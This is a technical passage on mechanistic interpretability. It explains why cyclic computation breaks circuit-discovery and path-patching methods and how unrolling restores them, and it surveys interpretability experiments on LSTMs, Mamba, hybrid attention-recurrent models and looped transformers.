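Automated methods and hand-made studies agree more about which components matter than about how they connect. Isolating Path Effects recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit (excluding the negative name movers), but only 47.6% of its connections. Neither figure accounts for components and connections that the method included but the hand-made circuit did not. The remaining disagreement could come from errors in the method, gaps in the hand-made circuit, or alternative routes that work equally well.

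In Geng and colleagues' test on new prompts, neither hand-made circuits nor those found by algorithms were consistently better at matching the model's answers. The hand-made indirect object circuit matched 99.0% of answers, compared with averages of 94.7% for ACDC circuits and 98.1% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. On a task of completing Python documentation, the hand-made circuit matched only 34.0% of answers, and ACDC circuits averaged 36.0%.

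The manual studies also explain what the components do, which none of these benchmark scores measures. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make errors, and it did. They could not have made that prediction from a list of connections alone, even one with a perfect CMD.

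## Why cycles break the definitions, and what unrolling restores

Every method described so far requires an order of the nodes in which all the arrows point forward. A network that feeds its results back into itself has no such order, so the methods fail, though at different steps.

If two nodes, u and v, feed each other, Treeify would have to copy u for v, then copy v for that copy of u, and so on without end. ACDC, the automatic circuit search, visits a node only after visiting every node which that node feeds, so it could not start with either u or v. Even a single activation patch becomes ambiguous, because u is downstream of itself and the next pass may erase the patch.

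The list of paths also becomes infinite. If an input x feeds u, the paths from x to v include

- x → u → v
- x → u → v → u → v
- x → u → v → u → v → u → v

and so on, with one more trip round the loop each time.

### A loop of two nodes

If both nodes are linear, we can still add up the paths. Let

u = x + c·v

v = b·u

Substituting the first equation into the second gives v = b·x + bc·v, and therefore

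v = b·x / (1 − bc)

The shortest path contributes b, and each trip round the loop multiplies the contribution by bc, which engineers call the loop gain. With b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the gain is 0.4, so the contributions are 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and so on. They add up to 1.33, the value the formula gives.

The two calculations agree only if the gain is between −1 and 1. The table shows what happens for other values of c, with b = 0.8, x = 1 and v starting at zero:

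| c | Gain | v after four passes | v from the formula | v if the loop keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.33 | Settles at 1.33 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 3.20 | No solution | Rises by 0.8 per pass |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.29 | −4 | Rises faster and faster |
| −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.39 | 0.36 | Swings ever more widely |

When c = 1.25, the equations reduce to v = 0.8 + v, which no number satisfies. If x were 0, they would reduce to v = v, which any number satisfies. When c = 1.5, the values u = −5 and v = −4 satisfy both equations, but a loop that starts anywhere else moves away from them. The formula also gives the effect of x the wrong sign, since a higher x raises v on every pass. The last row is easier to misread because 0.36 looks like an ordinary effect.

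A network that stops after four passes has a definite output in every row. The formula assumes the loop runs until it settles, so for this network it is slightly wrong when c = 0.5 and useless when c = 1.5.

For a larger loop, the matrix of direct effects, B, replaces the single gain. The sum B + B² + B³ + ... converges only if the spectral radius of B, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. In the two-node loop, the spectral radius is the square root of the absolute gain, which is 0.63 for c = 0.5 and 1.10 for c = 1.5. SAS's *The CALIS Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits path models, gives the same condition for total effects, and the program does not calculate total or indirect effects if the spectral radius is above 1.

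Path analysts were slow to accept loops. Boker (2018), in *The Reticular Action Model*, recounts that the statistician John Tukey in 1954, and Turner and Stevens in 1959, proposed letting variables affect each other. Wright replied in 1960 and treated reciprocal causes both with and without a lag. With a lag, v affects only the next value of u, so we can treat the values at different times as different variables. Without a lag, both equations must hold at once, as in the formula above. Around 1980 the psychologist Jack McArdle pointed out that the matrix formula for acyclic diagrams also gives the infinite sum for cyclic ones, but only if the later terms shrink to zero.

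### States that a further pass leaves unchanged

Some networks have a loop without a set number of passes. A deep equilibrium model, a design from 2019, uses a state z that a further pass through the loop would leave unchanged:

z = f(z, x)

Such a state is a fixed point. The software often finds it by solving an equation instead of running the loop, so there may be no sequence of passes to examine.

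We can still derive how the fixed point responds to a small change in the input. Let J be the matrix of slopes of f with respect to the state (its Jacobian), and D the matrix of slopes with respect to the input, both measured at the fixed point. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dz/dx = J·(dz/dx) + D

and hence

dz/dx = (I − J)⁻¹·D

If the spectral radius of J is below 1, we can expand this over passes:

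dz/dx = D + J·D + J²·D + ...

The first term is the direct effect of the input, and each later term adds the effect of one more trip round the loop. For the two-node loop, with u and v as the state, the result is again b/(1 − bc).

Unlike a linear loop, however, a nonlinear one can have several isolated fixed points with different slopes. An example from Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, reduces to

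z = z − z² + e²

where e is the input. Both z = e and z = −e satisfy this equation. For e = 0.4, the slope of the right-hand side with respect to z is 0.2 at the upper fixed point and 1.8 at the lower one, and its slope with respect to e is 0.8 at both. The sensitivity formula therefore gives 0.8/(1 − 0.2) = 1 at the upper fixed point and 0.8/(1 − 1.8) = −1 at the lower one.

Both answers are correct, because raising e raises one fixed point and lowers the other. Only the answer at the upper fixed point can be expanded as a convergent sum over passes (0.8 + 0.16 + 0.032 + ...). A loop that starts between −0.4 and 1.4 settles at the upper fixed point, while one that starts below −0.4 diverges to minus infinity. An equation solver could still return −0.4. Anyone attributing such a model's behaviour therefore has to state which fixed point the model used, and should check J before describing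 the result as a sum over passes.

The expansion also describes only small disturbances around a settled state, not how the loop reached that state. For a large change in the input, we have to find the new fixed point, and dividing the resulting difference among paths raises the same interaction problem as in an acyclic network.

### Causal models with cycles

Statisticians describe such systems with structural causal models, which have one equation for each internal variable, plus external inputs that are usually random. A solution is a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. An acyclic model has exactly one solution for any external inputs, because we can calculate the variables one after another. Bongers and colleagues study what remains true without this guarantee.

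A cyclic model can lose its solution because of an intervention. In one of their examples, e1, e2 and e3 are independent random inputs and the equations are

x1 = x2 + e1

x2 = x1 + x3 + e2

x3 = −x1 + e3

Substituting the third equation into the second gives x2 = e2 + e3, and the other two values follow. If an experimenter then sets x3 to 1, much as a researcher overwrites an activation, the first two equations require e1 + e2 = −1, which has probability zero for normally distributed inputs. The original model had a solution because the feedback through x3 cancelled the direct feedback between x1 and x2, and the intervention removed only the feedback through x3. Setting x2 to 1 as well removes the remaining loop, so the model has a solution again.

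Patching an acyclic network always produces an output, even if the activations are unnatural. When a network is defined by a fixed point, a patch could remove that fixed point and leave no output to measure, or it could add another and make the measurement depend on which one the solver finds.

A solution also contains less information than a running loop. Bongers and colleagues treat x = −x + e and x = e/2 as equivalent because the same values satisfy both. But if we run them as update rules starting from x = 0, the first alternates between e and 0 forever, while the second gives e/2 immediately. The equations for a recurrent network's final state are therefore not enough to explain how the network reaches it.

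When only the final state matters, a simpler solution is to replace the loop with a single node, provided the loop has exactly one output for every input. Bongers and colleagues prove that, under a condition of this kind, removing the internal variables preserves the effects of every intervention on the remaining ones. In the two-node loop with c = 0.5, we could replace u and v with a single node that multiplies x by 1.33. The new graph is acyclic, but it no longer shows how much of the 1.33 came from feedback.

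### Effects at equilibrium

A direct effect can also vanish once a system with feedback has settled. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, discuss a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Suppose one litre flows in per minute and the outflow equals the size of the drain times the depth of the water. With a drain of size 1, the depth settles at 1. If we double the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 2, the depth falls to 0.5, and the outflow returns to 1. The drain affects the outflow, but comparing the settled states shows no effect.

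Blom and colleagues argue that a single ordinary graph does not seem able to show both the effects of interventions and the statistical independences in this system, so they add separate nodes for the equations. They also show that when data come from this kind of equilibrium, a standard algorithm for inferring causes produces a graph with no straightforward causal reading.

Such algorithms normally rely on d-separation, a rule for reading independences off an acyclic graph. Sources disagree about how far it extends to cyclic graphs. Blom and colleagues say earlier work showed that it holds if the model is linear or its variables are discrete. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) say in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* that it can fail even for discrete models with exactly one solution. The two statements may depend on different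 assumptions about which parts of the model must be solvable. A stricter rule called σ-separation is valid for a broad class of cyclic models with unique solutions.

Ferradini and colleagues propose another rule, p-separation, for all models that have at least one solution and finitely many values for each variable. They cut the loop, guess the value at the cut, calculate the rest of the graph, and keep only the cases in which the value that comes back matches the guess. This method therefore assigns probabilities even when there are several solutions. For example, if two nodes copy each other, any shared value is a solution, and each is kept equally often.

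These rules matter most to someone who has to infer a graph from recorded data. Interpretability researchers do not have to infer one, but they still need to know what an intervention inside a loop measures.

### What counts as changing a node in a loop

For the two-node loop with c = 0.5, the matrix formula gives a total effect of u on v of 1.33. If we set u one unit higher and hold it there, v rises by only 0.8, because the feedback can no longer change u. We get 1.33 if we add one unit to u on every pass and let the feedback continue. In *Effect Analysis and Causation in Linear Structural Equation Models*, Sobel (1990) made the general criticism that, for variables inside a loop, the usual total effect does not measure how much one settled value changes per unit change in the other. Sobel defined a different effect, in which the researcher specifies which other variables stay constant.

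Adding a constant to a variable while leaving its causes connected is a shift intervention. A scale intervention multiplies the variable's equation by a constant instead. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, studied combinations of the two, which replace an equation f with

a·f + s

where a is the scale and s is the shift. Setting a variable to a fixed value is the special case a = 0.

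Their results apply to loops that contract, meaning each pass brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeated passes then lead to the same fixed point from any starting state. If we hold some variables fixed, the others still contract, so every part of the model has a unique solution too. Saha and colleagues prove that this remains true after any shift and any scaling by a factor between −1 and 1. A sequence of these interventions is equivalent to a single one of the same type.

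Counterfactual questions in these models are therefore well defined. To answer one, we take two copies of the equations with the same external inputs, intervene on one copy, and compare the solutions. In the two-node loop with c = 0.5, the equations still have a solution if we halve u or set it to zero, but multiplying u's equation by 2.5 raises the gain to 1 and leaves them with no solution.

A loop can settle without being a contraction. With b = 0.8 and c = 1.2, the gain is 0.96, so the loop settles, but a single pass multiplies a difference in v by 1.2 and can therefore move two states further apart. The theorem does not cover this loop, although the loop has a unique solution. Saha and colleagues also considered effects on whole variables, without dividing them between paths.

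Path-specific effects are less developed. The usual definition calculates each variable from its parents, those parents from their own parents, and so on, which never ends on a cycle. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, avoid this by using two versions of each node. The first behaves normally, and the second receives the changed information along the chosen path and normal values along all other arrows. They state that this definition also covers cyclic diagrams, but left that case for others because of its complications.

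We can apply their definition to the two-node loop by changing x from 0 to 1 along the path x → u → v. The normal values of u and v are both 0. The second version of u receives 1 from x and the normal 0 from v, so it equals 1, and the second version of v equals 0.8, which is the contribution of the shortest path. If we extend the definition by also selecting the arrow from v back to u, the second versions form a loop too, and the effect becomes 1.33. No selection of arrows gives 1.12, the combined effect of the first two passes, because the arrow from v to u is selected either for every pass or for none. To separate the passes, we need a different copy of the arrow for each one.

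### Writing out every pass

Unrolling provides these copies. If the two-node loop runs four times, the unrolled graph contains u1, v1, u2, v2 and so on up to v4, and the feedback arrow from v1 leads to u2 instead of back to u1. The input x feeds all four copies of u. Four paths lead from x to v4, with contributions of 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and 0.0512, which add up to the 1.30 in the table. Every arrow points forward, so Treeify finishes, ACDC has an order to follow, and patching u2 has a clear meaning. The graph is exact even if the gain is above 1, because it involves no infinite sum.

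A researcher needs to know the order of the updates to draw this graph. Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs*, study systems in which this order is unknown and experts can supply only a summary graph, which omits the times. One summary graph can correspond to several unrolled graphs, because an arrow from X to Y might mean that X affects Y immediately, one step later, or both. Assuming linear effects and no hidden common causes, Ferreira and Assaad determine exactly when the direct effect at a particular delay can be calculated from the summary graph and observed data. This is always possible when no cycle contains more than two variables, but sometimes impossible with longer cycles. A neural network's code fixes the order of its calculations, so this problem arises only if the researcher discards that order by working with the cyclic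 drawing.

The main drawback of unrolling is that it makes the graph much larger. Suppose a looped transformer has four blocks, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. A single pass has 2⁴ = 16 paths. Eight passes apply 32 blocks in sequence, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, paths. The number of direct connections between blocks grows from 6 to 496, because each block can pass information to every block applied after it, in the same pass or a later one. The weights are the same on every pass, but the activations change, so a path that matters on the second pass may not matter on the seventh.

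We could have fewer paths to track if we grouped them by how many times they enter each block. Each of the four blocks can be entered zero to eight times, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 groups. But grouping discards the order in which a path visits the blocks, which may be what the researcher wants to know.

Some networks also have no natural set of passes to unroll. If a model's computation determines when it stops, it might take five passes on the clean input and eight on the counterfactual one, leaving three with no counterpart for patching. In a deep equilibrium model, the equation solver's steps need not correspond to passes through the loop. Unrolling those steps would show how the solver found the fixed point, but a different solver could reach the same point by different steps.

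### Patching one pass or all of them

Once each pass has its own copy of a component, a researcher can patch one copy or all of them. The two choices can give very different results, even in the two-node loop. The figures that follow come from the loop's equations, with b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, not from measurements on a trained network.

Suppose we raise u by one unit on a single pass and then let the loop run normally. On that pass v rises by 0.8. On the next pass 40% of the change to u remains, then 16%, and after five passes about 1%. If we instead hold u one unit higher on every pass, v stays 0.8 higher for as long as the loop runs.

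An experiment that patches a single early pass can therefore give a score near zero for a component that the output depends on completely. Let the clean input be x = 1 and the counterfactual x = 0, for which u is always zero. Over four passes, replacing u with its counterfactual value has these effects:

| Passes on which u is replaced | Drop in the final v | Share of the clean output |
|---|---|---|
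| First only | 0.05 | 4% |
| Second only | 0.18 | 14% |
| Third only | 0.50 | 38% |
| Fourth only | 1.30 | 100% |
| All four | 1.30 | 100% |

Someone who patched only the first pass might conclude that u hardly matters, even though the input can reach v only through u. The loop erases most of the patch because x enters again on every pass and rebuilds the state.

The single-pass effects add up to 2.03, more than the output of 1.30. The loop is linear, but the effects overlap because the copies of u feed one another. The effects of an induction head and the S-inhibition head it feeds overlap in the same way.

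The feedback connection itself is even easier to miss. If we zero the value sent from v to u on every pass, the settled value of v falls from 1.33 to 0.8, so feedback accounts for 40% of it. If we zero that value only once, the effect on v after five further passes is about 0.4%.

Which kind of patch is correct depends on the purpose. A patch on one pass can show when the network uses a component, and researchers have to report the results separately for each pass. A patch held on all passes is a better test of whether the output depends on the component, but it combines everything the component does at different times. It also changes the network more. In a nonlinear loop, the replacement values for later passes come from a run whose other activations developed differently, so the combination of patched and unpatched activations may become less natural with each pass.

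How fast a one-off change fades depends on the loop. If c is 1.25, the gain is 1 and a change to u on any pass lasts until the end, so patching the first pass shows its full effect. Such a loop can store information, which a recurrent network must do to process a text one word at a time.

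## Experiments on networks that carry a state from word to word

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, can change the gain of its loop at every word. Each layer keeps a vector of stored values, the cell state c, and updates it as

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × new(t)

Here new(t) is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the current word and the layer's previous output. An output gate controls how much of the cell state the layer passes on. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its contents no matter how many words follow.

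For a given sentence, the unrolled graph is finite, with a copy of each gate for every word, so path methods apply.

### How an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied a two-layer LSTM on sentences such as "The boys behind the tree run". They measured the score of "run" minus the score of "runs". To isolate the subject's number, they took the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys" as a neutral word and averaged the gradient between that point and "boys". The chain rule splits this average into a score for each path through the gates. Lu and colleagues required the path scores to add up to the whole effect of the subject's number, which this method guarantees.

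In every type of sentence they tested, the same path had the highest score:

subject → candidate 1 → cell 1 → output 1 → candidate 2 → cell 2 → ... → cell 2 → output 2 → verb

The numbers refer to the layers. The information reaches the second layer while the network is still reading the subject, then stays in that layer's cell until the verb. Each step from one cell state to the next has a slope equal to the forget gate's value.

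| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Main path's share, singular subject | Main path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| A phrase with a noun | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| The same, plus an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The shares are fractions of the total positive contribution. Even 3% is large, since an equal split among 41,561 paths would give each about 0.002%. But Lu and colleagues call the contribution of the other paths insignificant by comparison, which the table does not support. In every row, the other paths together account for more than half of the positive contribution.

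A noun between the subject and the verb affects the verb through the same route, starting from its own position. In "The boys behind the tree run", "tree" pushes the model towards "runs". The subject's main path still makes the largest positive contribution in such sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model makes errors because the other noun outweighs the subject, not because it has lost track of the subject's number.

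They tested this by fixing gates at their average values. (Setting a gate to zero would close it and block other paths too.) Guessing would give 50% accuracy:

| What still varies with the sentence | Phrase with a noun | Phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Only the other noun's main path | 48% | 50% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
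| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

The last row is the best evidence for the opposing path, since blocking that path made the model more accurate than the intact model. The subject's main path alone gives roughly half of the intact model's advantage over guessing. Blocking the main path removes nearly all of that advantage, but Lu and colleagues did this by fixing the candidate values at the subject in both layers, which also blocks every other path that passes through those values.

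### Silencing a unit at every word

Lakretz and colleagues studied the same model in 2019 by disabling single units for the whole sentence. They found two units in the second layer that mattered for agreement over long distances. When Lu and colleagues divided the cell-state part of the main path into 650 paths, one per unit, the same two units consistently had the highest scores.

The two studies disagree about what these units do. Lakretz and colleagues assigned one unit to singular subjects and the other to plural ones. Lu and colleagues found that both units contributed for both singular and plural subjects, and that they also contributed when the verb came directly after the subject. They suspect the results differ because the earlier study treated zero as a neutral value. If a unit holds 0.8 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, setting it to zero would impair the network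 only on plural sentences, even though the unit's value distinguishes singular from plural in both cases.

Disabling a unit at every word also cannot show whether the unit was needed for processing the subject, for processing the words after it, or for predicting the verb. A path through the unrolled network includes this timing.

### The hidden state in Mamba

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that performs about as well as transformers of similar size. Its layers add their outputs to a residual stream. Within a layer, information can move between words in two ways. A short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, and a hidden state h carries information further:

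h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t)

y(t) = C(t) · h(t) + D × x(t)

Here x is the output of the convolution, A (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old state survives, B controls what the layer writes and C what it reads. The layer computes A, B and C from its current input. If we hold them at their recorded values, the contribution of position s to a later position t through the hidden state is

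C(t) × A(t) × ... × A(s+1) × B(s) × x(s)

After ten words, 35% of a contribution is left if A is always 0.9, and 90% if A is always 0.99. As with frozen attention patterns in a transformer, this calculation does not explain how the layer computed A, B and C.

### Indirect objects in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The first sentence of each prompt named three people, for example Isaac, Lucas and Lauren. The second repeated two of the names, as in "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the correct next word was the third name, "Lucas". The model answered correctly about 96% of the time.

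Mamba has no attention heads to patch, so the researchers patched the input to each layer at each position. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects, but this does not show whether a layer moves information between words or processes each word in place. To test this, they replaced the input to a layer's convolution with counterfactual values at every position. The hidden state receives only the convolution's output, so this also removes the original names from the state. They began with every layer blocked in this way and repeatedly restored the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to mostly process each word in place.

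Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then patched three parts of layer 39:

- **The convolution.** They patched its connection to each nearby position separately. The important connection led from a name to the position after it, so the layer stores each name one position late.
- **The hidden state.** Patching it changed the answer at every position from the one after the altered name to the end of the prompt.
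- **The output.** Only the output at the last position mattered.

The effects on the hidden state show how long the layer keeps the name, but they overlap, as in the two-node loop, so they should not be added up.

The researchers could also change the stored name by subtracting the average vector for one name from the input to the hidden state and adding the average for another. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Vectors from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the second sentence were much less compatible with them. Earlier layers must therefore mark the repeated names, but the study did not explain how. The account of GPT-2 small is more complete, because researchers have identified the heads that detect the repetition.

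For the automatic search, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed edge attribution patching to score each connection separately at every position, instead of adding up its scores over all positions. The resulting circuit had 85.2% accuracy and included some connections from layer 39 at positions other than the last. Removing all of these lowered accuracy only to 83.8%, so the search had included connections that contribute little to the task.

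### Induction in Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used path patching to find out how a 130-million-parameter Mamba model continues a repeated sequence. After "A B ... A", the model should predict B. The counterfactual sequence had a different token in place of B.

The researcher patched a layer's hidden state just before the second A, which replaced everything that state had retained from the text so far. In a transformer, they would have patched a head instead. They let the change reach the output by any route except other layers' hidden states. Patching layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, and patching layer 20 had the next most consistent effect.

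They then traced the path back through layer 17. Only one input to its hidden state mattered, the one at the position after B, and patching it lowered the logit by 9 to 17. That input comes from the convolution, so they next patched the convolution's inputs. Changing either A or B at its own position had a similarly large effect. The convolution therefore combines A and B one position after B, and the hidden state keeps the pair until A appears again. A two-layer transformer needs a head in each layer to do this. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same one-position delay in the indirect object task, and neither they nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso can explain it.

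Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied a similar task, in which the model has to recall the value paired with a key. Their interventions suggested that transformers and Based, another state-space design, store the pairs as they read, by induction. Mamba and other state-space models seemed to form the association only at the last state, in a single layer. Both studies found that Mamba forms the association mainly in one layer, but their findings differ on when this happens. Wang, Ge and colleagues studied a model trained on ordinary text, so differences in training may explain the different timing.

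### Factual recall and links that researchers cannot cut

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. They ran prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with "Pelé", then restored activations from the original run. In both models, restoring the residual stream had large effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

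In Pythia, the MLPs act at the early site and attention at the late one. In Mamba, the outputs of the hidden state act mainly at the late site, as attention does in Pythia, but no component has a strong effect only at the early site. Sharma and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding one component at its counterfactual values, which blocks the paths through that component. Blocking a layer's complete output reduced the effect of the restoration most at both sites.

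Sharma and colleagues had more difficulty cutting the link between two particular words in Mamba. In a transformer, setting a single attention weight to zero cuts this link. In Mamba, when they subtracted only the direct contribution of position s from the output at position t, the model could often still refer to word s, although the formula for the hidden state seems to allow the link to be cut this way. The convolution has already copied part of word s into the next three positions, and a nonlinear function then mixes it with the words there.

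They instead replaced the word's input to the convolution with an average, which cuts the word off from all later positions in that layer. When they did this to the subject in windows of ten layers, the probability of the right answer fell most in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. The experiment shows at which layers information leaves the subject, but not whether it goes straight to the last word or through the words in between.

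### A bottleneck without positions

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that restrict the flow of information in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They decomposed the weights into sparsely used parts and found that the diversity of information peaked at layer 20. Removing that layer changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1 for removing either layer 19 or layer 21.

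They multiplied selected activations in the layer by 2 or 5, and report that similar changes improved seven state-space models by an average of 8.27% on six benchmarks. The text gives a gain of 17.5% on a test of following instructions, but a comparison table shows the adjusted model at 72.5%, the same as the original score. The selection was broad, covering 590 of the layer's 768 directions.

This is evidence that layer 20 matters, but it does not identify a path. The method averages hidden states over positions, so it cannot show which words the layer connects. Layer 20 is also one of the layers Wang, Ge and colleagues found in their induction experiments, but nobody has shown that the two results share a cause.

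### Models with both attention and a recurrent state

Several recent language models are hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent state. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that in one of these, Qwen3.5, removing attention did more harm to answering questions from a text, while removing the recurrent layers did more harm to predicting ordinary text.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) patched the whole memory at the boundary between a context and a question. The context contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. When Qwen3.5-4B or Falcon-H1-3B kept only the stored attention keys and values, it could still look up words but almost never answered in the right language. With only the recurrent state, it kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy in choosing the language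 but could not look up anything.

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that resetting one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. They therefore also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each of these occurs in normal use, although the combination still does not. In at least 99% of cases, the answer had the word from the first context and the language from the second.

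In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found that the recurrent state can also contribute to retrieval. They gave models prompts stating, for example, that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. The model has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden". In the sequential hybrids they examined, recurrent layers carried the intermediate result to an attention layer, which used it to look up the place.

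Some recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced these layers' memories at the final word with those from a similar story in which Alice was in the kitchen. This multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. The factor was 2.7 in Nemotron-H, where swapping two places unrelated to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06.

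These results are compatible with the complete failure that Afendulev and colleagues saw. The replaced memories changed the odds but usually left "garden" as the top answer, and three of the hybrids showed no effect. Counting only correct answers would have missed this path. One model had the path but the larger model its developers derived it from did not, so architecture does not explain which models use it.

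### Dependence on positions and text length

Unrolling a recurrent network gives one graph for each text length, and averaging results over several texts requires their positions to match. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could use only the three sentence templates that had the names in the same places. They also reported separate results for each way of changing the names, because the changes affected different positions. They suggest labelling positions by their role, such as "second name", which would allow more varied sentences but would require someone to define the roles.

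Longer texts also have many more paths. In the LSTM, adding one adverb multiplied the number of paths by six. At that rate, ten more words would multiply it by about 60 million. Lu and colleagues expect the main path's share to keep falling with distance, until no path stands out.

Patching whole hidden states avoids this growth, but the important layers can still change with distance. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated their induction experiment with different numbers of tokens between the two occurrences of A. These are the changes in the logit of B after patching three of the layers:

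| Distance | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

Layer 17 matters most at every distance, but the second most important layer is layer 20 on the shortest sequences and layer 12 on the longest.

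## Experiments on models that loop over their layers or latent thoughts

Unrolling a looped transformer gives one copy of every attention head per pass, and the copies share the same weights. If they also had the same function, a researcher could study one pass and apply the result to the others. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this approach works best late in the computation, when little is still changing.

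### Loops that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 school maths problems. They treated the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama approached the fixed point quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In a model that settles, each layer has its own fixed point, so the residual stream goes through the same cycle of states on every pass.

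Attention patterns depend on the state and on fixed weights, so they settle when the state does. In all four models, a layer's attention pattern over the first eight passes was most similar to the same layer's patterns on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, although its attention drifted when it ran for more passes than in training.

The stability seems to come mainly from adding the original input again on every pass, as some models do. In randomly initialised networks, this made most designs settle, and none settled without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable either way.

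For some models the update has the form

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e)

Here x is the state, e is the input, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the influence of the starting state dies out only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Without repeated input, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.24 for Huginn, and 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of TinyLlama, Llama and OLMo-2. They warn that the analysis holds only for Parcae and the retrofitted models. Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream, so the equation does not describe them, and Huginn's 0.24 is weak evidence of whether it is stable.

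Even where the equation holds, the spectral radii describe only its linear part. If the state were a single number, with A = 0.5, and R had a slope of 0.7 at some point, the loop gain there would be 1.2 and the loop would not settle at that point. The measured distances are therefore better evidence of convergence than the spectral radii.

The linear part does matter, however. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number. With A = 0.25, predictions stayed about as good when the model ran for longer. With A = 1, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse.

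### What a settled loop conceals

Removing one pass at a time to test which passes matter has no effect once the state has stopped changing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove that after a loop reaches a fixed point, the block also has the same derivatives on every pass, and attribution graphs for different passes agree. These measurements don't show what the model did before it reached that point.

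Researchers trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple tasks with binary numbers. All were perfect on inputs of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Fifty models solved enough longer inputs for the researchers to test the effect of skipping one pass through the loop. None of the fifty lost a correct answer, so the test could not distinguish models that generalised well from those that did not.

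Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how many passes each position needed before its answer stopped changing. In their main task, each token is an operation, such as a particular reordering of four objects. At every position, the model must give the combined result of all the operations so far. The models that learned this solved the positions from left to right at a steady speed, which depended on how many passes they had in training:

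| Passes allowed for n operations | Speed needed (positions per pass) | Median speed measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed needed. But when models had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, they never went slower than about one position per pass, however many passes they had. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether training could have found a faster solution under the same budget.

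In these models, extra passes improve accuracy until the last position is solved. One model's accuracy on 32 operations rose from 13% after 4 passes to 51% after 16 and 99% after 32. Too many passes could reduce accuracy in models trained with few passes. In one group of these models, accuracy peaked at 97% after 16 passes and fell to 78% after 48.

Patching confirmed that the steady progress was causal. The researchers replaced the state at one position on one pass and let the model continue. The damage spread to later positions that the model had not yet solved but did not affect those it had, and the boundary between them moved at the measured speed. The damage never spread to earlier positions, but this is less informative because these models have no position labels. They can recover the order of the tokens only if attention is restricted to earlier positions, and that restriction would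 prevent such damage anyway.

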